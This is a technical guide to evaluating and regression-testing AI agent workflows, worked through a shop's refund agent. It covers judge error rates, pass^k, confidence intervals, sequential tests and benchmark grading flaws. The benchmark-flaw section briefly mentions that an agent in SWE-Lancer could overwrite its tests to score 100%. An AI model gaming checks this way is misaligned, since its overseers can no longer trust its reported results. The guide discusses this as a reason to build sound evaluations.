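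3. **Run the judge on everything.** For each kind of fault, record the misses and Δ. Record the false alarms on the good runs.
4. **Compare it with a person on a small sample of ordinary runs.** The person should have the same information as the judge but not its verdicts.
5. **Pin the judge.** Record its model version, prompt, settings and the software that runs it. Repeat the measurements after any change.

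For the fourth step, *MM-ToolSandBox* had three experts label 100 randomly chosen runs. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had people review only traces in which a judge had flagged an error, which is an efficient way to find false alarms but doesn't find errors the judge missed. Each customer-service trace took about 20 minutes to review, so 30 traces would take the shop about ten hours. The best judge located a real error in about 88% of its flags, but it both located and correctly explained the error in only about 65% of them. An engineer should read the trace before changing a prompt on the judge's advice.

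Changes to the software in the fifth step can matter even when the underlying model and the text it reads stay the same. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the program that serves the model, its recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Changes to the agent matter too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so reusing one set of measurements may make the wrong version look better.

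### When a judge may block a release

Suppose the shop blocks a release whenever the judge flags any run in a test of 100. Even if all 100 runs were good, a judge with a 10% false-alarm rate would block practically every release, and one with a 1% rate would block 63% of them. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the shop would need about 370 good runs without a false alarm.

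A judge's flag should therefore block a release automatically only if the question is narrow, the judge has all the relevant evidence, and its false-alarm rate on the shop's own runs is low enough for the size of the test. Otherwise, the flag should hold the release until a person has read the run. For the confirmation rule, that may mean reading a dozen traces, and finding even one payment made without consent is a good reason to stop the release. Flags about tone and clarity should only send runs for review, because the shop's staff may disagree about them.

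A pass from the judge should never override a failed code check. It is also weak evidence that a run is free of any kind of fault the judge missed during the injection test.

How much live traffic to judge depends on how much time reviewers have to check the flags. If the judge in the table read all 10,000 of the shop's monthly refunds, it would flag about 1,350. Reviewing those at 20 minutes each would take 450 hours. A random sample of 200 refunds would produce about 27 flags, which would take nine hours to review.

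## Decide how many runs to make and when a change counts as a regression

Even a perfect check covers only one run, and the next run of the same task may go differently. Setting the model's temperature to zero does not prevent this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, control code and temperature, running each for ten rounds on the same 500 coding tasks. Within a combination, the best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero did not consistently reduce the spread. In one case, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, but then one agent searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

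### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^3) and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (pass@3). pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep the one that works. pass^k suits the refund workflow because every customer gets one attempt and the shop can't discard a wrong payment.

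Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k. The best agent at the time, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. They also showed how to estimate the measure without bias. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no failure, so pass^3 is 47%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

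A team should calculate pass^k (the chance that all k runs succeed) for each task and then average the results. The coding model Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5% of runs in one of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. If every task were equally hard, its pass^5 would be about 10% and its pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds) would be above 99%. The actual figures were 49.1% and 76.2%, because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

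*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure consistency. A ratio of 1 means that repeated runs of a task always give the same result, so an agent that fails the same half of its tasks every time would score 1. The shop would need to consider the ratio alongside the success rate.

### Repeating a task is not the same as adding tasks

Suppose the shop has time for 100 runs and wants to know how often the agent handles customers' requests correctly. It writes ten tasks and runs each ten times. The agent always succeeds on eight of them and always fails on the other two, for 80 successes. The repeats added no information about other requests, so the shop has only ten independent results and a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With 100 independent results, the margin would be about 8 points.

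Most agents are less extreme. For n runs in total, with r runs of each task, the equivalent number of independent runs is:

n ÷ (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Devstral-2's results allow a rough estimate. If its 500 results in each round were independent draws with a 63.5% chance of success, the standard deviation between rounds would be 2.2 points. The actual figure was 1.1, because every round used the same tasks and only the variation within tasks remained. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so about a quarter of the variation was within tasks and three quarters was between them. With ρ at 0.74, ten runs of each of ten tasks provide as much information about new requests as single runs of 13 different tasks.

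The shop should therefore use its first runs to cover more tasks. Repeating a task is still the only way to measure pass^k, and it helps show whether two versions differ on a fixed set of tasks.

For that comparison, both versions should attempt the same tasks. If the new version happened to get harder ones, it would look worse without being worse. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the variance of the average difference over n tasks as:

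(s_x² + s_y² − 2 Cov(x, y)) ÷ n

where s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the two versions' scores. Versions of one workflow usually find the same tasks hard, so the covariance is positive and the difference is easier to measure.

Results from two tasks with the same name are comparable only if the starting state, tools, simulated user and checks also match. Jarmak rejected a planned comparison because one of the two set-ups altered the code repository before the agent saw it.

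Comparing two configurations on the same tasks can still mislead if you run each task only once. In one of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led the other by 0.054 over five tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. After three runs of each task, the lead was 0.0035 overall and zero on that task. The original gap came from one unusually poor run by the other configuration.

### 93 passes before the change and 88 after

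Suppose the shop shortens its prompt. The old version passed 93 of 100 runs and the new one passes 88. Before testing, the shop decided that a fall of 10 percentage points would matter. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is:

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 100) = 0.05 ± 0.081

The results are therefore compatible with anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. They are inconclusive because that range includes both no change and the 10-point fall that the shop wants to prevent.

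A simple rule covers all the possible intervals:

- If the whole interval is below a 10-point fall, the new version passes.
- If the whole interval is above zero and it extends to 10 points or more, the new version is blocked.
- Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

With 400 runs of each version and the same success rates, the interval would run from a fall of 1 point to a fall of 9. The new version would be worse, but it would pass because the whole interval is within the shop's 10-point threshold. If that result makes the shop uncomfortable, the threshold was too large, and the shop should choose a smaller one for the next release.

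Bhardwaj uses a different rule. A version fails if the observed fall is statistically significant and at least δ, the smallest fall that matters. It passes if the fall is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a fall of δ. In the example, a fall this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, which is not significant. With 100 runs per version, the test also had only about a 64% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, so the verdict is again inconclusive.

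If the true fall is exactly δ, however, that rule fails the bad version only about half the time, no matter how many runs the team makes, because the observed fall is smaller than δ about half the time. The paper nevertheless claims to prove a detection rate of 90%, or whatever rate the team specifies. When the rule doesn't fail the bad version, a well-powered test returns "inconclusive", so a person at least looks at the result.

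If both versions ran the same 100 tasks, the shop can learn more from the tasks on which they disagree. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, ignores the rest. If the change made no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. All three rows below produce 93 passes before and 88 after:

| Tasks only the old version passed | Tasks only the new version passed | Chance of a split at least this bad if nothing changed |
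|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 3 | 11% |
| 12 | 7 | 18% |

The first row is fair evidence of a fall, though five tasks are too few to show how large it is. The results in the other two rows could easily be due to chance. A team that saved only the totals could not tell these cases apart.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the fall and on two error rates. Suppose the shop accepts a 5% chance of blocking a version that is no worse, and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real fall. When it measures both versions, Bhardwaj's formula for the number of runs per version is:

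n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] ÷ (p_old − p_new)²

The values 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, the formula gives about 214 runs per version, or 428 in total. If the shop already knew that the old version succeeds 90% of the time, about 100 runs of the new one would be enough, because only the new version's rate would be uncertain.

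| Fall in success rate | Runs of the new version, old rate known | Runs of each version, both measured |
|---|---|---|
| 93% to 71% | 21 | 48 |
| 90% to 80% | 101 | 214 |
| 93% to 88% | 280 | 585 |
| 90% to 85% | 362 | 745 |

The first row shows the ticket-routing agent that got worse between Monday and Wednesday. A drop that large takes few runs to detect. Most changes to a new agent have large effects, which is why Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start. Mature agents need more tasks. Halving the drop the shop wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

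Small improvements in coding agents take an especially large number of runs to confirm. With the typical variation Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a two-point difference takes nine rounds of 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs, per agent. A one-point difference takes 36 rounds. Both figures are for a 20% chance of missing the difference, which is twice what the shop allows.

The shop has three ways to reduce the bill:

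- **Keep old results.** Saved runs of the old version can serve as the baseline, provided that the tasks, test environment and provider's model have not changed. This saves half of the 428 runs.
- **Use the same tasks for both versions.** If the new version fails every task that the old one failed plus another 10%, about 77 tasks are enough to detect the fall from 90% to 80%. Real comparisons need somewhere between 77 and 214.
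- **Start from a high success rate.** Anthropic recommends that a regression suite pass nearly 100% of the time. A fall from 99% to 89% takes about 92 runs per version, less than half as many as a fall from 90% to 80%, because an agent that rarely fails produces less random variation.

Jarmak advises choosing the smallest fall that matters before seeing any results, and giving no verdict if the budget allows too few runs to detect it. It's also a mistake to calculate the chance of detection afterwards from the observed fall. A small observed fall always makes the test look weak, so the calculation adds no new information.

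### What zero failures proves

Some faults should never happen, such as a refund without confirmation. If the shop makes 300 independent runs and sees none, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Statisticians summarise this as the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. (The slightly higher limits given earlier for model judges come from two-sided intervals.)

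A 1% limit is too high for a shop that issues 10,000 refunds a month. The shop would need 3,000 runs without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and even 3,000 successful kettle refunds would teach it little about how the agent handles customers who change their minds. A gate in front of `issue_refund` is cheaper and more reliable.

### Twenty checks and one false alarm

A team that compares versions on many measures will often find a "regression" by chance. Suppose the shop makes 20 comparisons, covering different kinds of request, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance is lower if false alarms tend to occur together, but still too high for a test that blocks releases.

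Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The team sorts the 20 p-values (the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing changed) from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Each comparison before that point counts as a regression. The chance of any false alarm then stays at or below 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. The correction makes real falls harder to detect, and at the strictest threshold, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 420 runs per version instead of 214.

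The shop can use fewer runs by repeating only the comparisons that raised an alarm, with entirely new runs. A given comparison has a 0.05² chance of raising a false alarm twice, so the chance that any of the 20 does is about 5%. On average, the shop would repeat one comparison per release. A real fall would have to show up both times, so the chance of detecting it drops from 90% to 81%.

The shop can also base the release decision on one measure chosen in advance, such as the overall success rate. An engineer would then use alarms on the other 19 measures only to choose which traces to read.

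### Stop early without cheating

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the answer becomes clear early. But the shop can't just recalculate its interval after every batch and stop when the result looks significant, because each recalculation adds another chance of a false alarm. Recalculating at five evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate of a test designed for 5% to about 14%.

A sequential test sets its stopping rules to allow for this. Bhardwaj adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a version that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the good version and a 10% chance of accepting the bad one. The test works as follows:

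1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After a pass, add ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90), which is −0.118.
3. After a failure, add ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10), which is +0.693.
4. If the score reaches ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95), or −2.25, accept the version.
5. If the score reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05), or +2.89, reject it.
6. Otherwise, make another run.

A failure is twice as likely from the bad version as from the good one, while a pass is only slightly less likely. One failure therefore outweighs nearly six passes. An unbroken series of 20 passes ends the test with acceptance, and five failures in a row end it with rejection. The shop can use a table instead of logarithms:

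| Failures so far | Reject if passes so far are no more than | Accept once passes reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | – | 25 |
| 2 | – | 31 |
| 3 | – | 37 |
| 4 | – | 43 |
| 5 | 4 | 49 |
| 6 | 10 | 55 |
| 8 | 22 | 67 |
| 10 | 34 | 78 |

For example, the shop rejects the version if the eighth failure comes on run 30, after 22 passes, but continues testing if it comes on run 31.

The test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the fixed number. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% case, but the paper's formula gives 54. If the true rate is about 85%, the average rises to about 80 runs, and some tests go on much longer. The shop should therefore set a maximum number of runs and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive. It should also run the tasks in random order, because 20 easy tasks at the start could end the test before the agent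 attempts a hard one.

This version of the test compares the workflow with a fixed standard, so it doesn't allow for uncertainty about the old version's success rate. Bhardwaj also suggests starting the score partway towards acceptance if earlier runs went well. This is risky after a change, because the head start is justified only if the new version behaves much like the old one. In the paper's worst-case calculation, a misleading head start could raise a 5% error rate to 37%.

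Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It stops testing when the 97% credible interval (the range that contains the true rate with 97% probability, under the tool's statistical model) is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 runs each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. Its scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

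The savings were smaller for pass-or-fail results, which still needed roughly 320 to 820 runs. Like the sequential test, the method requires random task order. It also delays stopping when the success rate is below 1%, so that it doesn't miss a rare success. The shop's agent rarely fails, so the shop could record each failure as a 1 and each success as a 0 to guard against missing a rare failure.

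### The AgentAssay experiments

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, published in March 2026, combines several of these methods into a tool for regression testing. It gives each task a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. One failed task blocks the release. If no task fails but some are inconclusive, or the tests covered too little of the agent's behaviour, a person decides whether to release.

For routine builds, the paper recommends at most 30 runs per task and calls this enough to detect falls of 15 percentage points or more. That is optimistic, because even if the shop knew that the old version succeeded exactly 90% of the time, 30 runs would detect a fall to 75% only about 65% of the time.

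The most novel part of the tool is the behavioural fingerprint. It reduces each trace to 14 numbers that describe:

- how often the agent used each tool
- how many steps and branches the run had
- how long and complex the final output was
- the mix of reasoning, tool calls and replies
- whether errors occurred, and whether the agent recovered
- what the run cost

The tool then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs with Hotelling's T² test, which extends the ordinary comparison of two averages to several measurements at once:

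T² = [n₁n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)] × dᵀS⁻¹d

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the difference between the average fingerprints, and S describes how the measurements vary together. A large T² means the fingerprints differ by more than chance would explain. In principle, this test needs fewer runs than comparing success rates, because a trace contains much more information than a pass or fail.

The experiments used 7,605 runs on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4. The agents did online shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The main comparison used four of the models and repeated each method 25 times for each of ten model-scenario combinations.

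| Method | New runs per comparison | Cost | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with the number of runs adjusted to the agent's variability | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| The same, with stored traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

According to the paper's summary, the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%, and fingerprints detected 86% of changes where pass-or-fail testing detected none. Elsewhere the paper gives 79% and 80% for the fingerprint methods and 98% for stored traces. These numbers are much weaker evidence than they appear.

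No regression took place in the experiments. Every model passed every run, so the success rate never fell and the test of success rates was correct to have a detection rate of 0%. The paper lists experiments with deliberately injected regressions as still in preparation.

It also doesn't mention any change to the prompt, tools or model between the runs compared using fingerprints. If there was no change, the 86% is a false-alarm rate. A fair test would deliberately make some versions worse, leave others unchanged, and report how often each method raised an alarm in each group.

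The 78% saving also depends on the perfect success rate. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time, close to the 20 consecutive passes in the worked example. An agent that sometimes fails needs more runs, about 54 on average at a success rate of 90%. The tasks were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens per run depending on the model, so the results may not carry over to long workflows with many tool calls.

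A correctly detected change in the fingerprint may not mean worse behaviour. If the new refund agent looks up the order again just before paying, its runs have more steps and cost more, but they are slightly safer. Other changes are harmful but don't change the fingerprint. An agent that refunds order 4471 instead of 4417 makes the same calls in the same order and writes a message of the same length. One of the paper's arguments for fingerprints doesn't account for this problem, because it treats the success rate as one of the fingerprint's measurements when the list of measurements does not include it.

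Fingerprints are still a reasonable way to choose which traces to read. The shop could also use them to detect when a provider has changed the model without announcing it. A change in a fingerprint should not block a release until someone has found out what changed and whether it matters.

Scoring stored traces, the last row of the table, costs nothing and is useful when the check is new. For example, the shop could apply its confirmation rule to last month's traces and find violations that nobody had noticed. But traces from the old prompt cannot show what an agent with the new prompt will do. The new agent might ask a question that the stored conversation doesn't answer. Bhardwaj acknowledges in the theorem on stored traces that detecting a regression requires new runs of the new version, so stored traces can supply only the old version's half of the comparison.

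### A rule for releases

The shop can block a release for any confirmed failure of a hard invariant, such as "no refund without confirmation". For a success rate, it can use the confidence interval to decide whether to block the release.

To confirm a failure, someone reads the trace and checks that the check was right and the test environment was working. Rerunning the task is no substitute, because ten correct runs don't change the fact that the agent once paid without permission. One such failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, or between 3 and 540 bad refunds a month. If the old version breaks the rule just as often, blocking the new one will not protect customers, and the shop should enforce the rule in code before releasing either.

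Before testing the new version, the shop writes down the smallest drop in success rate that matters, which tasks to run and how many runs to make. An inconclusive result should not count as a pass. The shop can make another batch of runs if it planned for one, or have a person decide. With 93 passes before and 88 after, that person can start by reading the new version's 12 failed traces. If most show the agent skipping an instruction that the shorter prompt left out, more runs aren't needed.

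## Build the regression suite, test it and keep it current

To compare versions, the shop needs a set of tasks it can run repeatedly. The easiest source is the workflow's own history, because past runs contain real requests and the shop already knows the outcomes of many of them.

### Turn past runs into tasks

The shop can build its first suite in seven steps:

1. **Collect past runs.** Take some that staff accepted, some that they corrected and some that they rejected or reversed. Anthropic suggests starting with whatever the team already checks by hand before a release, then going through the bug tracker and support queue, with the failures that hurt users most at the top.
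2. **Save the starting state.** The shop's database has changed since the run, so someone has to restore the order from a backup or rebuild it from the `find_order` result in the trace. The trace contains only what the agent looked up. If the agent failed to read an important record, the backup is the only source.
3. **Remove private data.** Replace each name, email address and customer number with the same made-up value everywhere, or `check_identity` will stop finding matches. Someone should also read the free text, because customers put phone numbers in their messages.
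4. **Write down the right result.** For a corrected run, this is usually the state after the correction.
5. **Add requests that the agent should refuse or simply answer.**
6. **Write a reference solution.** This is a sequence of calls and messages that passes every check, which proves that the task is possible.
7. **Run the tasks and divide them.** Tasks that the agent passes nearly every time form the regression suite. The others measure improvement, and each one moves to the regression suite once the agent solves it reliably.

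Here are five tasks the shop might end up with:

| Source | Request | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted run | Refund for the broken kettle | One refund of 64 dollars for order 4417 |
| Corrected run | Refund for one of two toasters on an order, where the agent paid for both | One refund of 40 dollars |
| Rejected run | Refund for a lamp, where the agent paid before the customer chose a replacement | No refund, because the simulated customer declines the offer |
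| Refusal | Refund for a 150-dollar mixer with an empty approval field | No refund, and a message that a supervisor has to approve it |
| Question | "How long do refunds take?" | No refund, and a correct answer |

The last two rows matter because an agent that pays too readily would pass a suite made only of missed refunds. Anthropic had this problem with web search in Claude and needed both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompt and the tests. The software company Red Hat describes an agent that, after an update, searches the web whenever a user writes "Hello". It suggests a test whose expected list of tools is empty.

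Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks, so the shop could begin with 50, including about 20 that should end without a refund.

This procedure can turn old mistakes into the standard. Nobody may have examined an accepted run, so the shop should apply its trace and outcome checks to every run before making it a task. It should also store the correct end state, not the agent's exact steps. Even answers that people write specifically for a test can be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* describes the effect of such errors on BIRD, a benchmark in which agents answer questions by querying databases. When 16 agents were re-evaluated, their scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms, and the top agent dropped to seventh.

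### Run agents whose results you already know

Before the shop trusts the suite, it should run it on scripted stand-ins for the agent. They need no model, so they cost almost nothing. On the kettle task, the shop could use these:

| Stand-in | What it does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Replies "Thank you for your message" and stops | Fail |
| Only talks | Claims to have refunded 64 dollars but calls no tool | Fail |
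| Reference solution | Repeats the good run | Pass |
| Reworded reference | Repeats the good run but writes "$64.00" | Pass |
| Seeded fault | Repeats the good run but skips the confirmation, pays twice or refunds order 4471 | Fail |

The do-nothing agent has exposed faults in τ-bench, a well-known benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses passed because in some tasks the user asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an unchanged database counts as success. Such tasks made up 6% of the retail set. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks.

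The shop's refusal tasks would have the same weakness if they checked only that no refund was issued. For the mixer, the test should also require the agent to look up the order and tell the customer that a supervisor must approve the refund. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool-use tasks, an agent that did nothing passed none of 397 tasks, which shows that a large suite can avoid the problem.

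Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success. The third part covers how openly the developers report the benchmark's limits. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. *MultiVerse* meets 28 of the 33 checklist items that apply to it.

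Several of the flaws have close equivalents in the refund suite:

| Flaw that Zhu and colleagues describe | Equivalent in the refund suite |
|---|---|
| In τ-bench, an agent could pass some tasks by printing the whole database, because the grader only searched for the right text | A reply that lists the price of every order passes a search for "64" |
| CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, counted an attack as successful if a command appeared in a log, even if it never ran | A check passes any run that contains a call to `issue_refund` |
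| KernelBench varied the numbers in its test data but not their layout, which inflated scores by about 31 percentage points | Every test order contains a single item |
| In OSWorld's browser tasks, changes to real websites broke 13 of 46 problems and lowered one agent's score by 28 points | A test reads the courier's live tracking page |

The agent must also have no access to the checks and expected answers, because in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving anything.

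Grading code can also overwrite the evidence it needs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one such fault in τ-bench's grading function. To work out the right result, the function resets the database and replays the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. τ-bench's own software takes the score before this matters. Chen's software graded each run again after it had ended, so its database check read the reference solution's database instead of the agent's and passed an agent that only said goodbye.

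Chen corrected the results of 4,320 runs by replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third among the four agents. Running a do-nothing agent beforehand would have revealed the fault.

To find out which tests of a grader are worth having, Chen then planted defects in three graders. Eight tests caught 54 of the 57 defects that had a measurable effect. The most valuable tests were the stand-ins that do nothing or only talk, which caught 15 defects that no other test caught. The three missed defects were all versions of a grader hiding its own errors. In a separate experiment, no test caught a grader that accepts the right number inside a longer one. The shop should therefore add a stand-in that promises 640 dollars, to check that the grader doesn't pass it for containing "64".

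Scripted stand-ins test the checks but not the choice of tasks. To test that choice, the shop can make a faulty copy of the real workflow, for example by deleting the approval rule from the prompt, and run the suite on it. If every task still passes, the likely explanation is either that the model asks for approval without being told to or that the suite contains no expensive order with an empty approval field. Reading a few traces will show which it is.

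### Grading errors that look like progress

A defective test can make a good agent look bad, and the higher score after the test is fixed can be mistaken for an improvement in the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems with the benchmark, including the overly exact number matching described earlier, ambiguous instructions, and tasks with random results that no agent could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these and used a less restrictive agent setup, the model scored 95%. The published figures don't show how much of the increase came from the fixes and how much from the new setup.

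Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at it. A broken task can also favour the wrong agent. Some tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) describes how a defect in control code can distort a comparison between models. Its agents answered questions by writing database queries, and a validator was supposed to reject any query that used `SELECT *` to request every column. By mistake, it also rejected `COUNT(*)`, which only counts rows. The agent received an error about something its query didn't contain, and tried unrelated changes until one worked. At least 79 of the 160 distinct queries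 the validator rejected were fine. The defect affected only the runs of one model, GLM, so a later model tested with the repaired validator would have an unfair advantage. The paper doesn't estimate the size of that advantage, because the model and the validator changed together.

A scoring defect can also create a difference between models tested at the same time. In *DRL*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 database questions. A faulty text pattern in the scoring code lowered all three scores and produced an apparent gap of 4 to 10 points between them. With the pattern corrected, the models scored 52.9%, 52.8% and 52.1%.

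Such defects are common enough for the shop to plan for them. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) lists six scoring defects in one project, four of which its researchers found only after reporting results internally. A recurring cause was disagreement about the denominator. The shop could have the same problem with "refund success rate" unless it decides whether correct refusals count. In *ArrivalBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-processing programs, rerunning part of the experiment revealed a defect that a code audit had missed.

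The shop should give the suite a version number and store it with every result. After repairing the suite, it has to reassess the old workflow as well as the new one. If the defect was in the scoring, it can rescore saved traces and end states. If the defect affected the agent during the run, as the faulty validator did, it has to run both workflows again.

### Choose which tests each change should trigger

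The control code needs as much testing as the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, on 50 tasks with the same model. The success rate did not improve significantly, and some early releases did better than later ones. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed modest improvements. *How good is your harness?* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best control code helped about as much as choosing the best model. Some control code also worked better with some models than with others, so a team has to retest the combination when either changes.

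| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole suite once, with extra runs of tasks that involve the edited rule |
| Tool definition or tool code | Unit tests and schema checks, then the whole suite once |
| Model or its settings | The whole suite, several times |
| Control code | Unit tests, then the whole suite once, including tasks with errors and long pauses |
| Judge | The labelled runs that measured its error rates, then a new grading of saved runs |
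| Outside service | A direct test of the service, then the tasks that use it |

Teams differ in how often they run tests that use a live model. Red Hat runs unit tests on every proposed code change, but considers live tests too slow and expensive for that and runs them nightly. In the Anthropic course that contains the insurer example, the suite runs every night and whenever someone proposes a change to the agent's instructions or the tests. *Building an internal agent* describes a team that runs live tests on every proposed change. The results are informative when all the tests pass or all fail, but most runs have a mix of passes and failures, so the team can't rely on them to block a change.

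That engineer is considering a rule that a test passes if the agent succeeds at least once in three tries. This would be a bad rule for the refund workflow, because an agent that skipped the confirmation 30% of the time would pass 97% of the time. Red Hat uses a stricter rule, running each request eight times and setting a minimum success rate, such as 85%, but an agent with a true success rate of 90% would still fail that test about one time in five. The release rule from the previous section avoids both problems by treating hard invariants separately and judging the success rate over the whole suite.

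Cost is a small obstacle for a conversational agent. Braintrust (2026), which sells evaluation software, put the cost of each successful conversational task at 2 to 3 cents with GPT-4.1. Suppose the shop allows 10 cents per run, to cover a more expensive model, the simulated customer and a judge. With 50 tasks, 20 changes a month and two releases, the schedule might look like this:

| When | What runs | New runs | Monthly cost |
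|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Unit tests, and code checks on saved traces | 0 | Almost nothing |
| Each change that could affect behaviour (20 a month) | Every task once | 50 | $100 |
| Every night | Every task once, on the version in use | 50 | $150 |
| Before each release (two a month) | Every task five times, on the new version | 250 | $50 |

The total is about $300 a month, or 3 cents for each of the shop's 10,000 refunds. Five nightly batches supply 250 runs of the old version as a baseline.

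Paying people to read failed traces costs more than the runs. If the new version fails 10% of its 250 runs, reading the 25 failed traces at 20 minutes each takes about eight hours. Runs are also expensive for coding agents. Braintrust's figures range from $0.73 to $5 per successful task, so 250 runs could cost up to $1,250.

If the refund agent's costs fall, it may be abandoning difficult requests, so the shop shouldn't treat lower costs alone as a good sign. Braintrust found that failing customer-service agents use fewer tokens than successful ones because they give up early, while failing coding agents use more.

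The suite also needs an owner. Red Hat makes the agent's author responsible for the expected results and for reviewing them whenever the tools, prompt or model change. It advises against writing many such tests while the agent is still changing every week, since they would go out of date faster than they added value.

### Instructions can go out of date by themselves

A workflow can get worse even if nobody edits it. For example, if the refund prompt gives the address of a courier's claims page and the courier moves the page, the address in the prompt will be wrong.

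In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in skills, the instruction files that agents reuse. Of 49 real skills, 22 contained at least one assumption that was no longer true. Typical causes were new versions of software packages and changes to the addresses or settings of web services.

A simple monitor could extract every address and version number from the instructions and check whether each is still current. In the study, this raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing important had changed, because many of the values appeared only in comments or examples. Fan and colleagues' tool, SkillGuard, uses a language model to decide which values the instructions depend on, then tests only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed.

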